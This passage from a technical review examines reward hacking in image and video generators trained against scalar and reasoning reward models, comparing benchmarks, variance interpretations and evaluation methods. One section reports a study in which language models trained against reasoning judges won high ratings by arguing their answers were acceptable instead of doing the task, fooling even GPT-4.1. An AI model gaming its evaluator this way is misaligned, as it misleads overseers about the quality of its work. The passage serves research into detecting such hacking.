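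Mao and colleagues found a drift penalty much less useful, since it held PickScore to 21.84, barely above the starting 21.70. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, the penalty had barely reduced the reward. The difference may be due to the penalty's strength, which Mao and colleagues describe as hard to set.

Ba and colleagues instead give each prompt its own targets. They generate 50 images per prompt, score them with four reward models and keep the *Pareto frontier*, the images that no other image matches or beats on every score. Training moves new images toward nearby points on the frontier, so the targets are scores that the generator has already reached for that prompt. GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse, and if it finds any, training drops the responsible reward model and returns to an earlier checkpoint. This check uses step-by-step reasoning only to monitor training, not to score each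 image.

With this method, 48% of images improved on both of the more accurate rewards, compared with 36% for the best alternative. Those two rewards were also training targets, so the human ratings are stronger evidence. Annotators preferred the method to the original generator 76% of the time, and to training on the single most accurate reward 61% of the time. All the reported win rates match whole numbers out of 93, so each is probably based on 93 judgments, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Choosing one accurate reward model may therefore provide much of the benefit.

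A generator can also supply its own reward. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho add noise to a finished image and measure how accurately the generator can identify that noise. They give higher rewards for greater accuracy, on the theory that a generator identifies noise best in images that resemble its training data and fit the prompt.

Kim and Cho tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that had already been trained with PickScore as the reward. That training had raised PickScore from 22.34 to 23.50 but lowered the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.54. Further training on self-confidence raised GenEval to 0.77, while PickScore fell to 22.73, losing about two thirds of its earlier gain. Self-confidence can also be hacked. When they trained on too many of the denoising steps, the generator produced blank or textureless images, from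 which the added noise is easy to recover.

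## Do generators hack reasoning reward models less?

In the published comparisons, generators trained against reasoning reward models usually end up better than those trained against scalar ones, and they show fewer of the familiar faults. But the reward models also differ in their underlying VLMs, their training data and often in how their scores are used in training. In the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, which used language models, training against reasoning judges produced a large apparent gain that came partly from deception.

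### RationalRewards on text-to-image generation

Wang and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train three image generators, each against three rewards. Besides RationalRewards, they used MultiReward, a combination of scalar scores from Zheng and colleagues' work on DiffusionNFT, and an untrained judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which can write critiques but has had no preference training. They tested the results on UniGenBench++, an extended version of UniGenBench. The figures in brackets are plain averages of the benchmark's ten category scores:

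| Reward | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.97 (60.97) | 60.71 (60.68) | 78.36 (78.35) |
| MultiReward | 60.12 (60.08) | 62.55 (59.58) | 75.61 (75.61) |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.53 (64.63) | 66.71 (62.71) | 80.17 (79.57) |
| RationalRewards | 70.34 (67.94) | 70.56 (65.78) | 82.60 (81.11) |

RationalRewards ranks first on every generator. (The paper's text compares its score of 70.34 on FLUX.1-dev with 62.55 and 66.71, but those two scores are for Stable Diffusion.) The overall score equals the average of the category scores for the untrained generators, but is higher than that average for most of the trained ones, by almost 5 points in one case. The paper does not explain why. If the category averages are used in place of the overall scores, RationalRewards improved Stable Diffusion by 5.1 points rather than 9.9, and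 MultiReward made it slightly worse rather than better. The ranking of the three rewards is the same with either measure.

RationalRewards' 3.8-point lead over the untrained judge on FLUX.1-dev comes from something in the preference training, because both can write critiques and the untrained judge is four times larger. The gap between RationalRewards and MultiReward is much weaker evidence about reasoning, since MultiReward also lacks a preference-trained VLM, a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a rubric.

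The category scores give better evidence of hacking than the overall scores. The score for rendering a requested style fell by 9 points on FLUX.1-dev, 12 on Stable Diffusion and 11 on Qwen-Image after training on MultiReward. We would expect such drops if a scalar reward pulls every picture toward one favoured look. With RationalRewards, the style score rose by about 2 points on two generators and barely changed on the third.

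Training with RationalRewards cut Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's text-rendering score by a third, from 15.23 to 10.05, even though text rendering is one of the dimensions the reward model grades. MultiReward raised the same score to 21.84. RationalRewards improved text on the other two generators, so it can evidently tell good lettering from bad. Stable Diffusion may produce legible text so rarely that the images in a group all get similar text scores, in which case the other dimensions determine which images training reinforces. Since the reward is a plain average, gains on those dimensions can also offset worse lettering.

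The choice of training prompts may also have favoured RationalRewards. Wang and colleagues kept prompts on which RationalRewards scored the generator's first images below 3.0 out of 4 on average. If they used the same prompts for every reward, they trained on cases where RationalRewards' scores had room to rise and MultiReward's may have had little.

### A closer match on image editing

EditReward is a better opponent than MultiReward, since it is similar in size to RationalRewards and the two share a dataset, from which RationalRewards used 30,000 pairs and EditReward 200,000. Wang and colleagues trained two editors and tested them on ImgEdit-Bench, which scores edits out of 5, and GEdit-Bench, which scores them out of 10:

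| Reward | FLUX.1 Kontext, ImgEdit | FLUX.1 Kontext, GEdit | Qwen-Image-Edit, ImgEdit | Qwen-Image-Edit, GEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.52 | 6.51 | 4.27 | 7.56 |
| EditReward | 3.66 | 6.88 | 4.25 | 7.77 |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.67 | 6.82 | 4.25 | 7.79 |
| RationalRewards | 3.84 | 7.37 | 4.38 | 8.29 |

RationalRewards wins all four comparisons, with less human preference data. It also uses a large teacher and a newer VLM than EditReward does, so the table can't show that written reasoning caused the lead. The table also doesn't show EditReward being hacked. Three of EditReward's four results are above the starting point and the fourth is only 0.02 below it, which looks like the effect of a weaker reward rather than a misleading one.

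The untrained 32B judge did no better than EditReward, so any benefit from its critiques was about the same as that of scalar training on human preferences. Wang and colleagues attribute the judge's result to the unstable scores that VLMs give without preference training.

PICA-Bench checks whether edits respect physics, such as reflections and shadows. Training with RationalRewards raised FLUX.1 Kontext's overall score on this benchmark from 41.07 to 44.25, although three of the eight aspects got worse. Qwen-Image-Edit's score rose from 49.71 to 54.11, with two aspects getting worse. The test included no scalar reward for comparison.

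If an edited image scores below 3.0 on any dimension, RationalRewards can use its written critique to rewrite the user's request to address the fault, and the editor tries again. A score alone couldn't guide that rewrite. One retry, with no training of the editor, brought FLUX.1 Kontext to 4.01 on ImgEdit-Bench and Qwen-Image-Edit to 4.43, both higher than with reinforcement learning. One retry also optimizes against the reward model far less than thousands of training updates do, so the editor has little opportunity to learn the reward model's weaknesses.

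### Sample images and training curves

The RationalRewards paper's evidence on reward hacking consists of sample images and curves. Images from Qwen-Image get visibly worse under a scalar reward even as the reward keeps rising, while those from the RationalRewards run stay good. The curves show the RationalRewards score on held-out prompts rising together with the benchmark score for both Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Kontext.

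The curves are stronger evidence than the sample images, because the benchmark is measured separately from the reward and the two could have diverged. For the scalar runs, though, the paper plots only the reward and its spread, so readers can't see when quality began to fall or by how much. Sample images are easy to cherry-pick, and no human raters compared the generators. The benchmark table does support the images in one case, since Qwen-Image lost 2.75 points under MultiReward. That counts as hacking even under the strict definition, if one accepts UniGenBench++ as the measure of quality.

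UniGenBench++ is an incomplete measure of reward hacking because it mostly checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, so a picture can pass with unnatural colours or a deformed hand. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found high-scoring artifacts under every reward tested, so a count of artifacts is an obvious addition.

The length of the runs also matters, because hacking often appears late in training. Wang and colleagues' list of training settings omits the number of steps, and the paper reports 384 GPU-hours for one run in the main text but 16 in the appendix. They also trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), which limits how far a generator can change. A reward model that resists hacking in a short, constrained run might still be hacked in a longer one.

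### Seven versions of one generator

The most useful image comparison is in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with UnifiedReward-Think. The paper introduced UnifiedReward-Flex, a reasoning reward model that chooses its criteria to suit each prompt. For a picture of a child healing a wounded animal, for example, it adds a criterion for storytelling. It learned to do this from 90,000 assessments by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Further training favoured correct verdicts and, when two assessments both reached the correct verdict, the one with better reasoning.

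They trained FLUX.1-dev against six rewards with GRPO and no drift penalty:

| Reward | How it scores | UniGenBench | Style category | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 59.39 | 85.10 | 62.18 |
| HPSv2 | Image-text similarity | 57.77 | 77.90 | 58.43 |
| PickScore | Image-text similarity | 58.63 | 79.70 | 58.76 |
| HPSv3 | VLM with regression head | 57.98 | 79.40 | 61.14 |
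| UnifiedReward | VLM, no reasoning first | 60.87 | 83.50 | 66.25 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | VLM, reasons first | 68.89 | 88.00 | 68.20 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | VLM, reasons first | 73.95 | 90.30 | 69.62 |

The first three rewards made the generator worse at following prompts and lowered its style score by 5 to 7 points, much as MultiReward did in the RationalRewards experiments. HPSv3 did this even though it is built on a VLM, so using a VLM is not enough to prevent the damage. UnifiedReward, which doesn't reason first, avoided most of it, and the two reasoning models avoided all of it.

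How much reasoning added depends heavily on the benchmark. On UniGenBench, UnifiedReward gained 1.5 points over the untrained generator and UnifiedReward-Think gained 9.5. On GenEval the gains were 4.1 and 6.0, so the reward model without reasoning achieved two thirds of the improvement, perhaps because GenEval tests only simple properties such as counts and colours, which require less reasoning. But the training prompts also came from UniGenBench, whose evaluator here was a version of Qwen3-VL-32B, while GenEval relies on an object detector. Flex is also built on Qwen3-VL. A reward model and an evaluator from the same family probably share some errors, and a generator that exploits those errors would look better on UniGenBench than it is.

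Part of the gain from UnifiedReward-Flex may come from a difference in how training uses it. It supplies win rates from side-by-side comparisons, as UnifiedReward-Think does in the Pref-GRPO experiments. Flex also supplies a win rate for each criterion, and adding these to the overall win rate raised its result from 71.13 to 73.95.

For video, the same team trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 with a small drift penalty. Its dynamic degree on VBench fell from 58.6 to 41.6 with the scalar VideoReward, barely changed with UnifiedReward-Think (58.3) and rose to 70.8 with Flex. This is the clearest case in which a familiar failure, loss of motion, appears under a scalar reward but not under a reasoning one in the same set-up.

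Even so, reasoning may not be what preserved the movement. VideoReward's motion score is biased toward frozen clips, a defect specific to that model. The two reasoning models also differ by 12.5 points, almost as much as UnifiedReward-Think differs from VideoReward. Flex adds a criterion for motion and physics in action-heavy scenes, so the criteria a reward model uses may matter as much as whether it reasons before scoring. In the paper's examples, some clips from the UnifiedReward-Think run also have weaker action than the originals, which the average doesn't show.

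### Token prediction and model size in RewardDance

RewardDance does not test whether reasoning reward models resist hacking, although it is often cited as evidence that they do. It compared the "yes" token with a regression head without any reasoning before the score, and the small gain on FLUX.1-dev (70.8 to 71.6) could be chance with only 240 prompts.

Size made a larger difference. Wu and colleagues trained generators against versions of the reward model with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The image columns give human ratings of prompt alignment out of 100. The last column covers Seedance 1.0, ByteDance's video generator, and gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won minus the share it lost against the starting model:

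| Size of reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 | Seedance 1.0, text-to-video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 67.0 | 74.1 | – |
| 1B | 70.7 | 74.9 | +28% |
| 2B | 72.4 | 75.3 | +32% |
| 4B | 72.2 | 79.5 | +41% |
| 8B | 73.0 | 81.6 | +45% |
| 26B | 73.6 | 84.8 | +49% |

Enlarging the reward model from 1 to 26 billion parameters added almost 10 points on Seedream and 3 on FLUX.1-dev, where most of the gain came by 2 billion. The step from 8 to 26 billion also helped a smaller version of Seedream less than the full one, so stronger generators seem to benefit more from a stronger reward model.

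These are good reasons to use a large reward model, but they are weaker evidence about hacking because the raters checked whether the requested elements appeared, not whether the picture looked natural. To assess hacking, Wu and colleagues rely on reward variance, which stays higher with larger reward models. At 2 billion parameters, it also stays higher with token prediction than with a regression head. They interpret higher variance as continued exploration, but variance doesn't measure quality.

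### Z-Reward and DeScore have no scalar opponent

Jin and colleagues ran the best human evaluation of a trained generator in this group. They trained the generator for 10,000 iterations by following the gradient of the Z-Reward student, and its scores for alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility all rose. Professional annotators then compared images from the trained model and the original on 400 held-out prompts, without knowing which model had made each image. The share of prompts on which they preferred the trained model was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which they preferred the original. Without ties, that would be about 71% against 29%.

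So the reward gains were at least partly real. But Jin and colleagues compared only the start and end of training, and quality could have peaked in between. They didn't train the generator against any other reward, so the result can't show that Z-Reward is harder to hack than a scalar model. The student also writes no reasoning when it scores, so if its scores held up well, they did so without a rationale.

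DeScore reasons before it scores. Wang and colleagues used it to train the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 with a form of GRPO and, separately, with Flow-DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse clips. On VBench, aesthetic quality rose from 54.7 to 64.5 with GRPO and to 61.5 with Flow-DPO. Image quality and consistency also improved, and dynamic degree rose from 52.7 to 54.1 with GRPO and to 54.2 with Flow-DPO.

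The clips kept moving, which is encouraging because training on video rewards often suppresses motion. But DeScore's instructions include a grade for whether the video shows the requested dynamics, and a scalar model trained on such grades might also preserve motion. DeScore compares the trained generator only with Wan2.1 before reward training. A natural control would have been to train Wan2.1 against the non-reasoning version of the reward model, which had already been trained for the accuracy tests.

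### What else changes along with the reasoning

The comparisons so far mix reasoning with several other influences:

| Comparison | What differs besides written reasoning |
|---|---|
| RationalRewards and MultiReward | VLM, teacher, rubric, preference data |
| RationalRewards and EditReward | Newer VLM, teacher, separate scores for each dimension |
| UnifiedReward-Think and UnifiedReward | Further training, and probably side-by-side comparison and win rates |
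| RewardDance, "yes" token and regression head | Neither reasons before scoring |
| Z-Reward or DeScore and the untrained generator | No other reward to compare with |

An experiment on text shows how much such differences can matter without any written reasoning. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems. A judge saw each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward was based on how strongly it favored "yes" over "no" when asked whether the solution was correct. Because the correct answers are known, the judge's errors can be identified without a second model.

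Wang measured hacking by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, F. If this share is F₀ before training, then

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later has a fooled fraction of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The next table gives the results for the smaller of two trained models, which had 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of held-out problems at the start. Judge accuracy is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one:

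| Judge | Judge accuracy | Fooled fraction late in training | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21% |

Within the Qwen family, the larger and more accurate judges were much harder to fool. Judges of similar size from different families also differed widely in how easily they were fooled. Across 12 combinations of judge and trained model, the rank correlation between judge accuracy and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The true uncertainty is larger, because several combinations share a judge.

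The numbers won't carry over to images, but the same caution applies. Replacing a reward model's VLM with another of the same size can change how badly a generator hacks it, and so can anything that makes the reward model more accurate. RationalRewards and EditReward differ in both VLM and accuracy, which could account for RationalRewards' lead even if its rationales contributed nothing.

Even the best judge in Wang's study, the 7B Qwen judge, did not improve the model's problem-solving. Accuracy stayed where it had started, while the judge's acceptance of the same held-out answers rose from 47% to 58%. A reward that no longer harms the model may still not improve it much, so an experiment on hacking should report both harm and improvement.

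### A controlled test on language models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, came much closer to changing only the reasoning. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a strong model as a gold judge in place of people. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, rated about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models on those ratings. Some learned to give the score directly. Others learned to write out their reasoning first, and their training started from the gold judge's reasoning.

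Both kinds of judge supplied expected scores for GRPO, with no drift penalty and up to 1,200 steps. The researchers trained three language models this way and had the gold judge rate their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The non-reasoning judges were hacked in the classic way, with their own scores rising while the gold judge's ratings began to fall. Under most of the reasoning judges, the gold ratings rose to very high levels. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B did far better with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge than with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning one. Accuracy doesn't explain it well either, because the trained judges of both kinds agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the gold ratings still declined, though hacking was less severe than with the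 non-reasoning judges.

In further tests, giving the non-reasoning judges a rubric written by the gold judge did not prevent reward hacking. Judges that reasoned at greater length led to higher gold ratings, which suggests that the reasoning written during scoring matters. But a judge that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, was much less effective. Part of the advantage therefore comes from richer training data, which the main comparison doesn't control for. Testing a judge that was trained on the gold judge's reasoning but scores without writing any would separate the two effects.

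When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models trained with reasoning judges had earned many of their high ratings by arguing that their answers were acceptable instead of doing what the user had asked. The gold judge overrated these answers too. The tactic also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the trained Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model, in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

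Some of the reasoning judges had been thoroughly hacked by a reader's standard, even though the gold ratings suggested that they had resisted hacking. A likely explanation is that a judge that learns the gold judge's reasoning also learns its blind spots, so optimising against the trained judge also finds the gold judge's weaknesses. The same problem could affect evaluations that score an image generator with a VLM related to its reward model, as in the UniGenBench results for Flex. Human raters or an unrelated measure would be a better check.

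### Does having to justify a score protect it?

RationalRewards attributes its results to the implicit regularisation that comes from making the reward model justify each score. If that is right, it should be easier for a generator to improve the picture than to raise the score without improving it.

Regularisation usually means an extra term in the objective, such as a drift penalty. The generator's objective has no such term here. It still maximises one number, which is now an average over the rationales the reward model might write:

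r(x) = Σ P(z | x) · s(x, z)

where x is the image, z a rationale and s the score that goes with it. The generator can raise this number by making the picture better. It can also make the reward model more likely to write a mistaken compliment.

Suppose a portrait has a malformed hand. The reward model detects the flaw 80% of the time and scores the image 2; otherwise it scores it 4. The average reward is 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 4 = 2.4. If the generator learns a pose or texture that hides the flaw from the reward model 80% of the time, the average rises to 3.6, though the hand is just as malformed. The reward model gives a coherent justification for every score. Fixing the hand would raise the reward to 4.0, so training rewards both hiding the flaw and fixing it, and the generator learns whichever is easier to find.

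The argument therefore requires rationales that are hard to fake, but a reward model can only describe what it detects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that RationalRewards inherits its teacher's blind spots. The argument also requires scores that follow from the rationales, which is doubtful for single images because the template puts each score before its justification.

Grading each dimension separately offers some protection against reward hacking. If a bias toward bright colours adds 0.4 to the grade for visual quality and nothing to the grade for text faithfulness, the average of the two rises by only 0.2. But a scalar model with one output per dimension would offer the same protection without writing out any reasoning.

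The experiments fit the argument poorly. The untrained Qwen3-VL-32B can justify its scores but was no better than EditReward as a reward for editing. The Z-Reward student does not justify its scores, yet people clearly preferred the generator trained against it. In the language-model study, judges that reasoned at length before every score gave top marks to answers that ignored the request. These judges still took much longer to exploit than judges that didn't reason, so reasoning can make a reward harder to exploit, but it did not remove the incentive to write for the judge instead of the user.

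## How can one tell that a generator is hacking its reward?

The reward rises both when a generator improves and when it exploits the reward model, so detecting hacking requires another measurement. Several claims that a reward model resists hacking are based on how widely the rewards are spread during training, but researchers disagree about whether a wide spread is a good sign.

### Is high reward variance good or bad?

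Wu and colleagues track the variance of the rewards over a sliding window of 1,000 training iterations. The variance stays high late into training with their 26-billion-parameter reward model, but shrinks early and nearly vanishes with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter models. They interpret low variance as mode collapse, in which the generator makes much the same high-scoring image every time, and high variance as proof that large reward models resist hacking.

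*UniWorld-V2* interprets variance the same way for image editing. An editor trained against a 3-billion-parameter VLM produced edits that strayed from the source image, and a 7-billion-parameter VLM reduced the problem. The variance collapsed early with both but stayed high with a 32-billion-parameter VLM. Because of this collapse, the paper counts the 7-billion-parameter VLM among those that led to hacking. Yet training against a VLM of that size raised the editor's GEdit-Bench score from 7.54 to 7.66, so the edits improved by that measure.

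Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in the RationalRewards paper. The standard deviation of their model's rewards falls smoothly during training, which they present as healthy convergence. EditReward's variance stays high, and they blame this for its unstable reward curve. MultiReward's variance is low, which they attribute to its failure to tell a strong generator's images apart. By Wu and colleagues' standard, EditReward would resist hacking and RationalRewards would be heading for collapse.

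Both interpretations can be right some of the time, because very different situations produce the same variance. Suppose a generator makes two images for each of two prompts:

| Situation | Rewards, prompt 1 | Rewards, prompt 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images differ in quality | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Same image each time, noisy reward model | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Same image each time, one hard and one easy prompt | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.04 |
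| Same image each time, with a trick that inflates the score | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| Varied images, all good | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the generator has collapsed to one image per prompt, although high variance is supposed to rule this out. The last row shows a harmless case with zero variance, like the *UniWorld-V2* edits that turn a car red.

If the scoring errors are independent, the variance is a sum of three parts:

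Var(r) = variance between prompt averages + average variance between images for the same prompt + variance of the scoring error

Rewards vary between prompts, between images generated from the same prompt, and between repeated scores of the same image. A developer can separate these three sources of variation by generating several images per prompt and scoring each one several times. If the score is a token probability, scoring an identical image again gives the same number, so the developer has to make changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as resizing the image slightly. A single figure for the variation in reward over 1,000 iterations combines all three sources with any upward trend.

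Variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the variance without changing how the images rank. The RewardDance reward is a probability, so it levels off near 1 as the logit gap grows. Two images with logit gaps of −1 and 1 get rewards of 0.27 and 0.73. If training raises both gaps by 4, the rewards become 0.95 and 0.99, less than a tenth as far apart, although the gaps still differ by 2. If small reward models give high rewards more easily, the variance of their rewards could shrink for this reason alone.

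If the variance of the reward collapses, the reward no longer distinguishes between the images, which is a good reason to look at them. But the collapse doesn't show whether the images are good, nor does high variance show that they are varied or that the generator isn't hacking.

### Scores from other reward models

A reward model not used in training can reveal hacking if its score falls while the training reward rises. But it has to be sensitive to the fault. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* tested this with its 202 pairs of clean and damaged images. DeQA scored the clean image higher in 104 pairs, about what guessing would achieve. MANIQA, another automatic measure of image quality, did so in only 80.

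The evidence that Flow-GRPO's drift penalty protects image quality also comes from DeQA scores. DeQA may well detect blur and noise, but a steady score doesn't rule out duplicated limbs.

Related scores can also rise together. Training on HPS raised the separate aesthetic score too, so a developer who checked the run with that score would have missed the hacking. It is safer to test a scorer on known failures before relying on it, as Li and colleagues did for motion with their frozen clips.

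### Benchmarks scored by VLMs

Many of the reported gains come from benchmarks judged by a VLM. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an image, its prompt and a list of requirements, and the model returns a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation for each requirement. In *ImgEdit* (2025), GPT-4o rates edits on instruction following, image quality and detail preservation, and neither of the last two scores can exceed the first. GEdit-Bench, from *Step1X-Edit* (2025), uses VIEScore, in which a VLM grades semantic consistency and perceptual quality.

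| Benchmark | Main judge | Scores | Open alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench++ | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of requirements met | Fine-tuned UnifiedReward 2.0, 72B |
| ImgEdit-Bench | GPT-4o | 1 to 5 | ImgEdit-Judge, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| GEdit-Bench | GPT-4.1 | 0 to 10 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |

A benchmark's name doesn't always identify the VLM that did the scoring. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) gives GPT-4o as the official judge for ImgEdit-Bench, but *UniWorld-V2* and *VIBE* (2026), a paper on another image editor, used GPT-4.1. *InstructionCrafter* (2026) describes VIEScore as a protocol rather than a fixed metric, and runs it with Qwen3-VL.

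Such differences may help explain why the untrained FLUX.1 Kontext scores 3.52 on ImgEdit-Bench and 6.51 on GEdit-Bench in the RationalRewards paper, but 3.71 and 6.00 in *UniWorld-V2*. These gaps are larger than the editor's gains from training on EditReward, so comparing scores across papers is risky.

RationalRewards started from one Qwen3-VL model and learned from another, while the main judges come from Google and OpenAI. Wang and colleagues report that they followed each benchmark's prescribed protocol, so their editing results probably don't depend on a judge from the same family, which counts in their favour. Using any of the three open alternative judges would create that overlap, because all are built on Qwen models. The one for UniGenBench++ is also a reward model, fine-tuned on 300,000 of Gemini's judgments.

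VLMs from different companies can make the same mistakes. In the language-model study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 also overrated answers from a model that had been trained against other judges. A benchmark's ability to reveal hacking therefore depends on how often its judge catches flaws that the reward model misses. Suppose the judge overlooks 20% of all malformed hands. If its errors are unrelated to the reward model's, it will catch 80% of the malformed hands that a generator has learned to get past the reward model. If both VLMs tend to miss the same kinds of malformed hands, it might catch only 30% of them, even though its accuracy on ordinary images is unchanged.

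The *UniGenBench++* paper reports that its rankings of generators closely match human rankings and remain similar when other VLMs are the judges. This is good evidence that the benchmark can compare ordinary generators. It is weaker evidence for generators trained against a VLM related to the judge, because that training favours images that such VLMs overrate.

Judges agree less with people on image editing. ImgEdit-Judge matched human ratings almost 70% of the time on 60 images, but *ImgEdit* counts any score within one point as a match. By that rule, two people picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would match 52% of the time. *The Promise of RL for Autoregressive Image Editing* (2025) ran VIEScore with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller judge, and found correlations with human ratings of 0.54, 0.37 and 0.40 on three sets of edits.

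Small changes in a benchmark score may also be due to chance. On UniGenBench++, the 95% interval for Google's Imagen 4 extends about 0.7 points either way when the score averages four versions of the prompts (short and long, in English and Chinese). With one version, it would be about twice as wide. The RationalRewards results appear to use only the short English prompts, so FLUX.1-dev's loss of 0.85 points under MultiReward is weak evidence of hacking. Qwen-Image's loss of 2.75 points is stronger evidence.

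The benchmark defines its overall score as the plain average of its ten category scores. RationalRewards reports higher totals than this average for most of its trained generators, so the lower averages calculated from its category scores are the correct totals.

The choice of weights can also hide hacking. WISE, a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, weights consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetics at 0.1. Training the larger Janus-Pro on HPS changed these scores by −0.018, −0.073 and +0.100, so the total fell by 0.017. With equal weights, the total would have risen by 0.003, hiding the declines in consistency and realism.

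### Measuring diversity separately

A reward reduces each image to a number, so it can't show whether a generator's images look alike. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) illustrates this with sample images from two generators whose reward scores are similar. One still makes varied images that fit their prompts, while the other, trained with a method called TDPO, has lost much of its variety and makes images that miss much of the prompts' meaning.

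A simple measure starts with several images for one prompt, each from different starting noise. A vision network turns each image into an encoding e, and the developer averages the distances over all pairs:

D = average of (1 − cos(e_i, e_j))

D is 0.02 if every pair has a similarity of 0.98, and 0.3 if every pair has a similarity of 0.7. The number means little by itself, because "a red circle on a white background" leaves less room for variety than "a street in summer". It is more useful to compare it with the untrained generator's D on the same prompts.

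Diversity can't replace a measure of quality. Random noise is very diverse, and oversaturated images can be too if they show different scenes. D can also miss a narrow change, such as a generator starting to depict nearly all doctors as White, if the backgrounds and poses still vary. Detecting that change requires counting how often the attribute appears across many images.

### Blind human comparison

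Ba and colleagues define reward hacking by what people think of the images, so human judgment is the reference and the automatic measures approximate it.

The result depends on what the raters judge. Wu and colleagues' image raters checked only for the requested elements. *UniWorld-V2* had people choose the best edit separately for instruction alignment and image quality, and they preferred the trained FLUX.1 Kontext to the original on both criteria. The trained editor also beat FLUX.1 Kontext Pro, a more powerful official version, overall because it followed instructions better, but the separate question about image quality revealed that it was slightly worse in that respect.

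Human raters can also repeat the reward model's mistakes. If the model learned to favour vivid colours from quick human choices, raters who choose quickly may favour them too. Asking raters about specific faults, such as malformed hands, unrequested text or missing motion, should help. Raters also need to see several images per prompt from each generator, since one image can't show that a generator always draws the same picture.

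With n independent judgments and no ties, the margin of error for a preference near 50% is about 98/√n percentage points, or about 10 points for 100 judgments and 5 for 400. A small study can therefore miss a real decline.

### Why training length matters

Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that proxy rewards tend to track real quality early in training, so almost any reward model can look safe in a short run. *GARDO* (2025) uses the strict definition of hacking, under which a generator that maximises the proxy reward has a lower true reward than the starting model. Real training runs stop well short of that maximum, so they can reveal hacking but can't rule it out.

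The number of training steps is a poor guide to how hard a run tests the reward model. Under HPS rewards, the collapse came around step 160 in the Pref-GRPO experiments and soon after step 1,200 in the UCLA team's experiments, which used a different generator and settings. A test that stopped at step 1,000 would have missed the later collapse.

Stopping early can even reverse a comparison. Take two imaginary reward models that follow Gao, Schulman and Hilton's best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), where d is the distance from the starting model:

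| Reward model | α | β | Quality at d = 1 | Quality at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 1.50 |

At d = 1, A looks slightly better, but at d = 3, B is twice as good. A's quality is the same at both points, though it is rising at the first and falling at the second, so you can't tell that the generator has passed its peak quality by comparing the start and end of training.

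*UniWorld-V2* trains for the same number of steps with each size of reward model, but one reward may move the generator further per step than another. The RationalRewards paper gives two conflicting training times, which on 16 GPUs would mean a run of either an hour or a day. Its stable curves would be much stronger evidence against reward hacking if the run lasted a day, though even then it would matter how far the generator had moved.

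### What a sound test would report

A sound test would train the same generator against each reward model, with the same prompts, algorithm and drift penalty, and continue until at least one run clearly fails. If none does, the runs may simply have been too short for hacking to appear. It would repeat each run with different random seeds and report the following at regular checkpoints:

- the reward on held-out prompts, and the generator's distance from its starting point
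- the reward variance, split into differences between prompts, differences between images and scoring error
- the separate category scores from a VLM of another family, along with the share of known flaws that this VLM catches
- the diversity of images for the same prompt, relative to the untrained generator
- blind human preferences against the untrained generator, with separate questions about the prompt, image quality and specific faults

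The human comparisons are probably the hardest part to arrange, but not very many are needed. Testing two reward models, with one run each and 400 image pairs at each of five checkpoints, would require 4,000 comparisons. By contrast, Wang and colleagues started with 80,000 preference pairs to train RationalRewards.

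## How can a reward model that reasons still be hacked, and what helps?

In a reasoning reward model, a vision encoder converts the image into numbers, the VLM writes a rationale from those numbers, and the model then outputs a score. A generator trained on that score can learn to exploit a flaw at any of these stages. The remedies differ. One makes the score depend more on the rationale, while another makes it depend less.

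### Defects that the encoder loses

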